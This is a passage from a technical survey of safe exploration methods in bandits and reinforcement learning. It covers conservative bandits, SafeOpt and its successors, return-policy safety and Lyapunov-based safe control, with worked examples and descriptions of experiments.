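In practice, Conservative UCB is more cautious than the floor requires. The simplest confidence interval in Wu and colleagues' paper extends √(2 log(*Ks*³/δ)/*s*) either side of the measured average after *s* plays. With four alternatives and δ = 1/10,000, an arm with a measured average of 0.6 needs 142 plays before the interval's lower end rises above zero. Until then, the algorithm counts every play as zero reward, so each one must be offset by nine default rounds, about 1,280 in total, even though the arm is better than the default.

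Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, checked how much of the loss comes from these estimates. They simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true budget, and its regret almost matched ordinary UCB's. So the floor itself added little regret, and most of the extra regret came from loose lower bounds. Their own algorithm counts the rewards received, minus an allowance for luck. If the most promising arm fails the check, the algorithm looks for another promising arm that passes before using the default. They also showed that regret falls if a manager checks the total only at intervals, since the learner can then make up for a bad stretch before the next check.

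The learner must be more cautious when the default's average reward is uncertain, though Wu and colleagues proved that the order of the regret stays the same. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) gives a way to avoid some of this added caution. Suppose the learner knows only that the default earns between 0.4 and 0.6, and considers an action identical to it. A check that takes the worst case for the action and the best case for the default gives 0.4 − 0.9 · 0.6 = −0.14, so the action seems to use up budget. But the two rewards are equal, so the action must add at least 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.04. Cheng's check puts a single bound on the difference between the two rewards.

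In simulations with 20 earlier observations of varied actions, this reduced the share of rounds spent on the default from 88.2% to 19.4%. Re-evaluating all past trials with the latest data reduced it to 0.5%. When the earlier observations covered only the default, the share was 94.1% without this change, 91.8% with it, and 12.1% with re-evaluation. A learner can use a long record of the default to estimate how much reward it can risk losing, but learns little from it about which alternatives are worth trying.

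### Extensions to related actions and comparisons

When actions resemble each other, trying one gives information about the others. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action by a list of features, such as the topic of an advertisement and the age of the viewer, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Its algorithm, CLUCB, runs the same check as Conservative UCB, using the worst weights that still fit the data. The paper proves that the number of rounds in which CLUCB plays the default stays below a constant, however long the run.

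*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) bounds the expected total loss against the default by an allowance that grows only logarithmically, rather than by a percentage. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) considers learners that see no rewards, only which of two items a user prefers. Developers often fine-tune language models on this kind of feedback.

The learner can infer differences in quality from preferences but not the overall level, so a lower bound on total quality may never become tight. Deb and colleagues show that using CLUCB's check in this setting can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the learner knows the default's quality exactly. The learner also gains no information from showing the default next to itself, because the user's choice is a coin toss. Their algorithm instead shows the default next to an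 item the learner needs more information about. Only the better item of each pair counts towards the floor, so the learner can show a user a very poor answer beside a good one without breaking the rule.

### A floor for every round

A running total lets good rounds pay for bad ones, which may be acceptable for revenue but not for patients. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require the expected reward of every single action to be at least 1 − α times that of the default. Savings are useless under this rule, so the learner explores by departing slightly from the default. It plays

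(1 − ρ) · default + ρ · random direction,

where ρ is small enough that even the worst direction costs no more than the permitted fraction. If the default earns 0.5, α is 0.1 and a full step in the worst direction would earn −1, ρ is 1/30. These small variations gradually reveal the weights, until the learner can certify more distant actions as safe before playing them.

The learner needs to play the default only on the order of log *T* times in *T* rounds, but the bound on this number grows with 1/α⁴, so halving α can multiply the bound by 16. In a simulation with a default worth 0.5 and a floor of 0.4, expected reward began at about 0.475 and stayed above the floor throughout the 3,000 rounds shown. The method requires actions that the learner can blend, such as doses or machine settings, so it may not suit a company choosing between two website designs.

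The per-round floor applies to a treatment's expected effect, so in a clinical trial, a treatment that helps most patients and kills a few could still meet it. The rule therefore may not protect every patient, although Moradipari and colleagues suggest it would. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extended the floor to networks of cooperating learners, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applied it to learning across several tasks.

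### When a loss has no limit

The budget works only if there is a limit to what one trial can lose. Wu and colleagues assume that every arm's average reward lies between 0 and 1, which is why Conservative UCB can set the lower ends of its intervals at 0 or above. With a default of 0.5 and α = 0.1, a trial can't cost more than 0.45. Suppose instead that a trial could destroy a machine worth 1,000 in the same units. The learner would need 20,009 default rounds before it could risk one trial, and after that the constraint would permit it to destroy the machine. For a possible loss of *M*, the number of rounds is

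(*M* + (1 − α)μ₀)/(αμ₀).

This grows without limit as *M* does. If the loss has no upper bound, no budget is enough, and the learner has to play the default forever.

Even when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a catastrophe can exhaust the budget by preventing any further reward. Suppose a trial crashes the only drone, so the reward is 0 in every later round. The floor still rises by 0.45 per round because it depends on the reward the default would have produced. A budget of 50, accumulated over 1,000 default rounds, lasts for 111 rounds after the crash. The bandit model excludes this case by assuming that the default is always available in the next round.

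Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that in an MDP, an action can look safe for one step and still lead to states where good performance is hard to recover even with the default policy. But they assume ergodicity, which excludes crashes. Yang and colleagues' lower bound for MDPs has the same form as their bandit bound, with the default's expected reward per episode in place of μ₀, but each episode starts afresh. Both results therefore cover only mistakes the learner can recover from.

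Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, dropped the safe default and made ruin permanent. The learner starts with a fixed sum, adds or subtracts each reward, and stops for good if the sum reaches zero. Suppose each play wins or loses 1, the best arm wins 60% of the time, and the learner starts with 5. Even if it plays the best arm from the start, it has a 1% chance of losing the first five rounds and being ruined. Trying worse arms raises that risk, and a ruined learner loses all the reward it would have earned in the rest of the run. Riou and colleagues proved that no policy can guarantee sublinear regret in this problem. They note that Wu and colleagues avoid it by assuming a default that can always rebuild the budget, and that most of the applications they have in mind, such as testing new medicines on patients, lack one.

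## Testing only points certified safe: SafeOpt and its successors

Constrained MDPs and conservative bandits both let good trials offset bad ones. A stricter approach requires every trial to score at or above the safety threshold. It suits problems in which similar settings have similar effects, because the learner can then use each result to certify nearby settings as safe. A learner that starts from a safe setting never has to test an uncertified one, as long as its assumption about smoothness is right.

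*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned their drone with a modified version of it. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes SafeOpt's confidence bounds as the most popular way to identify the safe set.

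### How SafeOpt picks the next trial

SafeOpt needs a finite list of settings, a seed set, the threshold *h*, a kernel and a Lipschitz constant *L*. From its Gaussian process it calculates, for every setting *x*, an interval that very probably contains the true score. Call the lower end of the interval *l*(*x*) and the upper end *u*(*x*). The intervals can narrow as results come in but never widen, because SafeOpt keeps only the part that the old and new intervals share. Each round has four steps:

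1. Update the safe set. SafeOpt certifies a setting *x*′ if some setting *x* already in the safe set satisfies *l*(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*, where *d* is the distance between the two.
2. Find the expanders, which are the certified settings where a good result could certify something new. For an expander, *u*(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h* for at least one *x*′ outside the safe set.
3. Find the potential maximizers, which are the certified settings that could still turn out to be the best. Their upper ends are at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set.
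4. Try the expander or potential maximizer with the widest interval.

When the trials end, SafeOpt recommends the certified setting with the highest lower end.

Suppose a machine has a dial with settings 1 to 40. The safety threshold is a score of 4, and the score can change by at most 2 from one setting to the next. The operator knows that setting 2 is safe.

In the first round, SafeOpt can try only setting 2. The result narrows the interval for that setting's score to between 10 and 12. Even a score of 10 is 6 above the threshold, which is enough to certify settings up to three notches away, so the safe set now contains settings 1 to 5.

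In the second round, setting 5 has the widest interval, from 5 to 17, because it is farthest from the tested setting. A score of 17 would be the best so far and would certify settings beyond 5, so setting 5 is both a potential maximizer and an expander. SafeOpt tries it, and its interval shrinks to between 13 and 15. The safe set now extends to setting 9.

By the third round, SafeOpt no longer considers setting 1. Its interval runs from 8 to 12, so it can't beat setting 5, and it is too far from the edge of the safe set to certify anything new. SafeOpt tries setting 9, which has the widest interval, from 4 to 18. The result is low, between 6 and 8, and adds only setting 10 to the safe set. For the fourth trial, SafeOpt again picks the candidate with the widest interval. The candidates include setting 10, which might extend the safe set, and settings 4 and 6, which might score higher than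 setting 5.

Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, Safe-UCB, which tries the certified setting whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. On 100 random functions with 100 safe starting points each, its average regret was higher than SafeOpt's. It sometimes got stuck at a local peak because it skipped low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones.

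### The best setting within safe reach

SafeOpt isn't guaranteed to find the best setting on the whole dial. Suppose settings 12 and 13 are unsafe and setting 30 would score 20. To certify setting 30 from a setting below 12, SafeOpt would need a margin so wide that it would also certify settings 12 and 13. A long row of safe settings that all score 5 would also stop it, because a setting must score at least 6 to certify the next one.

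Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting that a learner can reach safely. They define a one-step reachability operator, which takes a set *S* of safe settings and adds everything the learner could certify after measuring all scores in *S* to within ε:

*R*_ε(*S*) = *S* ∪ {*x* : *f*(*x*′) − ε − *L* · *d*(*x*′, *x*) ≥ *h* for some *x*′ in *S*}.

Here *f* is the true score. Applying the operator repeatedly to the seed set *S*₀, until it adds nothing more, gives the closure *R̄*_ε(*S*₀). A learner that relies on the Lipschitz condition and knows scores only to within ε can never certify a setting outside this closure. The benchmark *f*\*_ε is the highest score inside it.

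SafeOpt's main theorem has five conditions:

- The score *f* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance.
- The RKHS norm of *f*, a number measuring how complex a function is relative to the chosen kernel, has a square of at most *B*.
- The seed set contains at least one setting, and every setting in it is truly safe.
- The noise in each observation averages zero, whatever happened before, and never exceeds a fixed limit.
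- SafeOpt makes its intervals as wide as a formula involving *B* requires.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the entire run scores at least *h*, and from trial *t*\* onwards the recommended setting scores within ε of *f*\*_ε. The number *t*\* is the smallest *t* for which

*t*/(β_t γ_t) ≥ *C* · (*N* + 1)/ε²,

where *N* is the number of settings in *R̄*₀(*S*₀), *C* = 8/log(1 + 1/σ²), and σ² is the noise variance in the model. The other two symbols belong to the formula for the width of the intervals.

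### How wide the intervals must be

In the 2015 theorem, each interval extends √β_t standard deviations either side of the prediction, with

β_t = 2*B* + 300 γ_t log³(*t*/δ).

Here γ_t is the maximum information gain, the most that *t* trials could reveal about the function, and δ is the failure probability.

Chowdhury and Gopalan proved a much tighter bound in 2017, and most later work uses it or a close variant. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, write it as

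β_t = *B* + *R*√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ))).

Extreme noise values must be at least as rare as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation *R*. The notation also changed, so the interval now extends β_t standard deviations instead of √β_t, and *B* limits the norm instead of its square.

Mixing the two conventions can cause errors. The paper that introduced StageOpt, a successor to SafeOpt, uses the new formula but still assumes that the square of the norm is at most *B*. This is harmless if *B* is at least 1, but if *B* is 0.25, the norm could be as large as 0.5 and the intervals might be too narrow.

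With *B* = 1, *R* = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the 2015 formula gives intervals of 886 standard deviations either side in round 30, and the later one gives 1.5. If the learner can also reach about 1,000 settings, σ is 0.1, ε is 0.5 and γ stays at 10, then *t*\* is about 7 trillion trials with the 2015 formula. The matching theorem for StageOpt, which uses the later formula, gives about 160,000 trials just to expand the safe set. The drone needed 30 trials. Both theorems show that the search ends, but neither gives a realistic estimate of how long it takes.

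In experiments, researchers usually fix the multiplier at a small number such as 2 or 3. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, explain that the norm is hard to estimate in practice and that a multiplier of 2 provides safety for each trial separately, not for the whole run.

### Films, spinal stimulation and a drone

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on recorded data, where a bad choice could not hurt anyone. One test used the MovieLens-100k dataset, in which 943 people rated 1,682 films. The researchers used one group's ratings to learn 20 numbers describing each film, then ran the algorithms on other users for 300 rounds each. An algorithm could recommend only films the user had rated, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user's rating was below the average of all ratings.

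For one user, the starting point was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5, the top rating. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which were above the threshold. GP-UCB, a standard Bayesian optimization algorithm with no safety rule, recommended an unsafe film, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, on its fourth try. Across the whole test, SafeOpt made some unsafe recommendations, but very few.

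The other test concerned electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after injury. Bad electrode configurations can cause pain and set back rehabilitation. The data came from 351 stimulations of injured rats, covering 126 configurations. A configuration counted as safe if it produced enough muscle activity. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable set. But the researchers had fitted the kernel to these recordings, so SafeOpt began with better information than a doctor would have about a new patient.

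The drone was the first physical robot tuned with this method. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant because in practice it is one more number for the user to guess. They certified new pairs of gains using only the lower ends of the intervals. To test whether a certified pair was an expander, they added an imaginary result to the model at that pair, equal to the upper end of its interval, and checked whether this certified any new pairs.

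They used flight performance as the measure of safety, reasoning that an unstable drone scores badly over five seconds. They had to set the safety threshold below the starting controller's score to leave a margin for certifying nearby controllers. They also built into the model the assumption that changing either gain by only 0.05 to 0.1 would change performance greatly.

### Spending fewer trials on the safe set

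A learner that maps its entire safe set may waste many trials on settings that nobody will use. SafeOpt compares the widths of confidence intervals to decide whether to expand the safe set or improve the score. This comparison makes little sense if safety and performance are measured in different units, as a gripper's temperature and grip force are.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) separates expanding the safe set from optimizing within it. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first tries only expanders, choosing the one with the widest confidence interval each time, until the safe set stops growing. It then runs an ordinary optimizer inside that set. In simulations on random functions, StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found high-scoring settings sooner.

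StageOpt also chose stimulation patterns for a person with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) trying to regain the ability to grip. The patient completed 564 trials over ten weeks, each using one pattern from a 32-channel electrode. The algorithm learned from comparisons between patterns. None of the patterns it chose was unsafe, and the doctors were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, its patterns worked better than the best one the doctors had chosen.

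This is much stronger evidence than a replay of old data, but it comes from a single patient. The method also assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same, so some of the improvement over ten weeks could have come from the patient's recovery.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, reduced the waste further with GoOSE ("goal-oriented safe exploration"). GoOSE works with any ordinary optimizer and expands the safe set only towards settings that the optimizer proposes. It keeps a pessimistic set of settings it has certified using the lower ends of the intervals. It also keeps an optimistic set, based on the upper ends, of all settings that could still turn out to be safely reachable.

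The optimizer proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If the setting is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE tries it. Otherwise GoOSE runs trials at certified settings that could help certify the proposed one, or others on the way to it. Eventually it either certifies the proposed setting or drops it from the optimistic set. If it drops the setting, the optimizer proposes another. In the worst case GoOSE still explores everything it can safely reach, so the limit on the number of trials is much the same as before.

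Turchetta and colleagues also applied GoOSE to MDPs with predictable transitions, where it also requires a safe path to and from each state. In a simulation with terrain data from 16 sites on Mars, a rover had to find a route to a goal without crossing slopes steeper than 25 degrees. GoOSE found a first route with 30% as many samples as an earlier method that explores in all directions, and another method, SEO, needed 38% as many. SEO required far less travel during exploration, 0.7% as much as the earlier method compared with 12.7% for GoOSE, but it does not guarantee finding a route where one exists.

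Another way to save trials is to measure directly how much each one would reveal about safety. If a setting has probability *p* of being unsafe, the learner's uncertainty about it is its entropy,

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The entropy is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 0.33 when *p* is 0.1. Bottero and colleagues' algorithm, ISE, tries the certified setting expected to reduce the entropy of some other setting the most. A trial expected to lower the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 therefore has a value of 0.36.

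ISE needs no Lipschitz constant *L*. Bottero and colleagues showed the advantage by running StageOpt on a function that falls towards the threshold without ever reaching it. StageOpt counted almost every setting as an expander when *L* was too small, so it wasted trials far from the edge of the safe set. When *L* was too large, it could run out of expanders and stop exploring too early. ISE also accounts for noise that varies between settings, and it does not need a finite list of settings. Such a list becomes unmanageable with more than about three parameters. The researchers ran ISE with five, and ran a version that searches along one random line at a time with nine and ten.

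ISE only explores. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) adds a second measure, the information that a trial would give about the best score in the safe set. The algorithm tries the setting with the highest value on either measure. The paper proves that it eventually certifies everything within safe reach and learns the best score there to any desired precision. Because the algorithm has no *L*, the paper redefines safe reach as what the learner could certify with any Gaussian process whose intervals contain the true function. The safety guarantee still depends on the right kernel and a correct *B*.

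### Reaching settings that SafeOpt cannot

None of these algorithms can cross a gap of unsafe settings. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) does so for machines that an operator can interrupt during a trial. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event with one result, but a robot passes through many states during a trial, and a safe controller can take over before the robot fails.

GoSafe works in three stages. It first runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state. It then tries safe controllers from other starting states to learn the states from which each can keep the robot safe. Finally, it tries controllers from anywhere on the list, including uncertified ones, while monitoring the robot's state. If the robot reaches the border of the states from which a known controller can rescue it, GoSafe switches to that controller. If the robot never reaches the border, GoSafe adds the new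 controller to the safe set and explores around it as before.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. GoSafe found a second safe region containing a controller slightly better than the best one SafeOpt could reach, and the pole never fell. The search took longer, with 100 trials in the second stage alone. An optimizer that discourages failures but does not rule them out found an equally good controller within 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but the pole fell 10 times in the first run and 7 in the second.

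GoSafe finds the best controller overall only if that controller always keeps the robot in states from which it can be rescued. It also needs trials that can be stopped partway, but as Losalka and Scarlett note, it may be impossible to change a drug dose once a patient has received it.

Their own solution is for problems where raising one variable, such as the dose of a toxic drug, can only increase the risk. They reverse the threshold, so that toxicity must stay at or below *h*, and assume that toxicity never falls as the dose rises and that a dose of zero is safe for every type of patient. The safe doses for each type of patient then form an unbroken range from zero up to some maximum. With no gaps to cross, the learner can get arbitrarily close to every safe dose.

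The algorithm, M-SafeUCB, is also simpler than SafeOpt. For each type of patient, it finds the highest dose at which the upper end of the toxicity interval equals the threshold. Among these doses, it tries the one with the greatest uncertainty. It doesn't need to look for expanders, because it always tests at the limit of what it can certify as safe. Its bound on the number of trials doesn't depend on the number of settings within safe reach, whereas SafeOpt's bound grows in proportion to that number.

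Losalka and Scarlett simulated a trial in which toxicity was 1/(1 + e^(−5·dose·age)), with dose on a scale from 0 to 1, age on a scale from 0 to 2, and a toxicity threshold of 0.9. The highest safe dose is 0.44 at age 1 and 0.22 at age 2. M-SafeUCB traced this boundary almost exactly without giving an unsafe dose. The method's assumption that a zero dose is safe fails when going untreated is dangerous.

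### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Most of SafeOpt's recent successors keep its three sets but change how they calculate the intervals. The standard formula assumes that the noise is equally strong at every setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) aims to cover other kinds of noise by optimizing over sampled scenarios. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derives its safe set from a different type of uncertainty bound and proves safety for each iteration.

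LoSBO, which Fiedler and colleagues proposed in 2024, relies on a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant to determine the safe set. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) drops Lipschitz distances and instead counts a state as safe when the upper end of the Gaussian-process interval for its danger is within the limit. It is designed for environments where actions have partly random effects and for handling unfamiliar objects.

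*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) builds on SafeOpt-MC, a version of SafeOpt that handles several safety constraints, to adjust the coverage of communication networks. A bad setting gives some users poor reception, but the operator can fix this by changing the setting back.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) departs further from the original idea by correcting the width of the intervals during the run. After each trial it updates a running number by

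η · (*e* − α),

where *e* is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, α is a target rate of violations, and η is a step size. This number then determines the multiplier β for the next round. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, one unsafe trial raises the number by 0.95, and it takes 19 safe trials to bring it back down. The learner can therefore recover from a poor initial choice of β, which a fixed multiplier does not allow. But it learns that β was wrong from an unsafe trial, and if that trial destroys the machine, the correction comes too late.

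## Keeping a way back: return policies, Lyapunov functions and backup controllers

SafeOpt can test any certified setting next because an operator can switch directly from any setting to any other. A robot has to travel from one state to another, and it can't always return. The floor of a crater may be flat and harmless, but a rover that drives down a slope too steep to climb will be stuck there. For systems that move between states, many researchers therefore count a state as safe only if the learner can still get back from it, and they make the learner check this before each step.

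People often learn this way. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice flying a model helicopter who spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, then quickly puts it down. Until the novice is more skilled, the helicopter stays low enough to land safely if the novice shuts it down. Skiers likewise avoid slopes that end in a valley without a lift.

### Policies that can get home

Moldovan and Abbeel made the ability to return their definition of safety. The learner starts in a home state *s*₀ and follows an exploration policy. At a random time somebody recalls it, and it switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

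P(the learner reaches *s*₀ after the recall) ≥ δ.

Here δ is the chance of getting home, so a high δ is safe, whereas most other papers use δ for the failure probability. The probability accounts for both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about the environment, which Moldovan and Abbeel represent as a belief, a probability distribution over possible MDPs. The recall is equally likely at every step and, with γ = 0.999, comes after about 1,000 steps on average. The user can set δ below 1 because in most environments some unlucky sequence of events can break the system whatever it does.

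Moldovan and Abbeel found counter-examples to simpler definitions of safety. One such definition labels states and actions as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. It fails because safety depends on the whole policy, including how often it takes a risk, so the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. In a simplified version of their example, an action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end each time the learner takes it. A learner that takes it once gets home 90% of the time, while one that repeats it until the recall gets home only about 1% of the time.

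The learner also needs to know which way back works, not just that one exists. Suppose a room has two exits, one leading home and the other into a trap, and the learner has no idea which is which. Whichever exit leads home, some return policy takes it, but the learner can't tell which policy that is, so it gets home only half the time. This resembles the Heaven or Hell problem, except that the learner can stay out of the room.

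The learner also cannot rely on an average of the possible environments. Suppose a gate on the way home either always opens when pushed or never does, and the learner considers both equally likely. In the averaged model, each push has an independent 50% chance of opening the gate, so ten pushes would open it with probability 99.9%. The true probability is still 50%, however many times the learner pushes.

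### Making the definition computable

These examples don't rule out δ-safety as a definition, but it is hard to compute with. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. An algorithm that is fast in every case would also give fast solutions to many other problems for which nobody has found one.

They therefore replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check. Their planner uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty wherever the learner is unsure what an action will do. If a move either always works or never does, and the learner believes with probability *p* that it works, the penalty is 2*p*(1 − *p*) per attempt. For the gate this is 0.5 per push, and the estimated chance of getting home falls from nearly 1 to 0. That is too pessimistic, but Moldovan and Abbeel proved that the estimate never exceeds the true chance,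 so every policy that passes the stricter test is δ-safe.

Planning then takes two steps. The learner first finds the best return policy, which is an ordinary MDP problem. It then looks for the exploration policy that earns the most reward, including a bonus for visiting poorly known places, while keeping the estimated chance of return at δ or above. This is a constrained MDP, which linear programming can solve. After every move, the learner updates its belief and plans again.

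Moldovan and Abbeel first tried this in simulated grid worlds where each square had a height from 1 to 5. The learner could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. An ordinary explorer got stuck before it saw the whole map, while the safe one uncovered all of it. In one layout, moving east would cut off the way back if an unseen square had one particular height out of the five possible, so the true risk was 0.2. The planner overestimated the risk as 0.4, so it made the move only when δ was 0.6 or lower.

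A larger simulation used height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so craters were much easier to enter than to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much each explorer reduced uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in entropy |
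|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained explorer learned the least because it promptly got stuck in a crater. A planner that used the averaged model without the penalty did equally badly, even with δ set to 0.98. At δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all. The safety check also slowed planning from 1.6 seconds per step without a constraint to 5.9 seconds at δ = 0.98, which adds up to about a day for the whole run.

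The definition does not cover harm along the way, so a robot that injures somebody and then returns home still satisfies it. Moldovan and Abbeel note that a user can add other constraints, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, but somebody has to know that set in advance.

### SafeMDP: safe, reachable and returnable

SafeMDP learns which states are dangerous and checks the way back separately. The algorithm comes from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, by the three researchers who later designed GoOSE, and it extends SafeOpt to a finite MDP. The learner knows exactly where every action leads but not which states are safe. A Gaussian process estimates a safety score for each state. SafeMDP certifies a new state *s* only if it passes three tests:

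- Safe: *s* passes SafeOpt's test, in which a state certified earlier vouches for it.
- Reachable: a single action leads to *s* from a state certified earlier.
- Returnable: the learner can get from *s* back to the earlier certified states, passing only through states that meet the safety test.

The return may take many steps, so the algorithm works backwards from the old certified set. It marks every safe state from which one action leads into that set, then every safe state from which one action leads to a marked state, and repeats until it finds no more. The learner then takes the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval. The states in the seed set must be connected by safe paths, but the seed set can be a single state if the learner can stay there.

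With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the failure probability, the learner never visits a state below the threshold and never gets stuck. It also eventually maps, to any chosen precision, everything it can safely reach and return from.

The researchers tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars with a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. In 525 rounds the algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version without the return test obeyed the slope limit but soon reached a place from which it had no safe move. A version with the return test but no slope limit drove across the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, because it treated every square on its map as reachable from every other. The successful run used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, and the researchers had to tune the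 kernel to get both safety and useful exploration.

SafeMDP avoids the large linear program that Moldovan and Abbeel solve at every step, but it needs perfect knowledge of where actions lead. It therefore does not cover wheels that slip or motors that respond late.

### A cheaper version and its proof

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because the work grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSafe-MDP, the algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, estimates a state's score by averaging the measurements taken within a distance λ of it. It keeps running totals for every state, so each new measurement takes the same small amount of work. The interval around the estimate extends *L*λ plus an allowance for noise on each side. With the experiments' settings and a grid of 1,600 squares, this half-width is 0.35 after one nearby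 measurement and 0.10 after 100. It never falls below *L*λ = 0.08, because the true scores of neighbouring squares may differ by that much.

The proof that the learner stays above the threshold is a short induction. The seed set is safe by assumption. Suppose every state certified up to round *t* − 1 is safe. A new state *s* enters the set only if some certified state *s*′ satisfies *l*(*s*′) − *L* · *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≥ *h*. As long as the intervals are correct, the true score *g*(*s*′) is at least *l*(*s*′), the lower end of its interval, and the Lipschitz condition gives

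*g*(*s*) ≥ *g*(*s*′) − *L* · *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≥ *l*(*s*′) − *L* · *d*(*s*, *s*′) ≥ *h*.

So *s* is also safe, and the same argument applies in the next round. The intervals are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the guarantee covers the entire run. The algorithm admits only states that have a way back, so the way back needs no separate proof.

On terrain data from Mars, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The paper reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states, nearly three times as many as the earlier method, but the 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 squares. CoLSafe-MDP also needs more measurements than the methods it was compared with, which could matter more than computing time if each measurement requires driving on Mars.

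### Lyapunov functions

SafeMDP can search for a return path because its map has a finite number of squares. A pendulum's angle and speed vary continuously, so a computer cannot check its states one by one. For such systems, control engineers use a Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy. We can tell that a marble rolling in a bowl will settle at the bottom without tracing its path, because it loses energy to friction.

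A Lyapunov function *v* gives every state a number, which is 0 at the state where the system should come to rest and positive everywhere else. Consider the region of all states with *v*(*x*) ≤ *c*. Let *f* be the rule that determines the next state, and suppose that the policy π lowers *v* from every state in the region except the resting point:

*v*(*f*(*x*, π(*x*))) < *v*(*x*).

If *f* is also Lipschitz continuous, the system never leaves the region and eventually comes to rest. Engineers call such a region a region of attraction. The condition covers only one step but guarantees a return over any number of steps.

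In an example with invented numbers, a pole's lean *x* grows by half at every step unless a motor pushes back. The next lean is 1.5*x* + *u*, where the push *u* is limited to 1 in either direction. The controller pushes back with a force equal to the lean, up to the motor's limit. When the lean is 1 or less, each step halves it. Above 1, the motor is at its limit and the next lean is 1.5*x* − 1, which is smaller than *x* only if *x* is below 2. From 1.8 the pole moves to 1.70, 1.55, 1.33, 0.99 and 0.49 on its way upright. From 2.2 it moves to 2.30, 2.45 and 2.68, and then it falls. The Lyapunov function *v*(*x*) = *x*² therefore decreases at every step if the pole starts with a lean of less than 2 to either side, and these starting leans make up the region of attraction.

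A learner that knows the pole's behaviour only roughly must assume the worst case. If its prediction of the next lean can be wrong by 10% of the current lean *x*, the next lean could be as large as 1.6*x* − 1, and the learner can certify only leans below 1.67. Once more data have cut the error to 2%, it can certify leans up to 1.92. It can collect these data while staying within the leans it has already certified.

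*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) builds a learning algorithm on this principle. The algorithm starts with a controller that works in a small region around the resting point, which an engineer can often design from a rough physical model. A Gaussian process gives confidence intervals for the next state. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the largest region in which the upper bound on the next value of *v* is below the current value. Within this certified region, it tries the action whose result is least certain, provided the system will stay in the region. It then updates the model and repeats. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region is inside the true region of attraction at every stage.

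After 30 measurements in a small demonstration, the algorithm had reached the largest region it could certify. It also improved a neural network that balanced a simulated pendulum, and the pendulum never fell.

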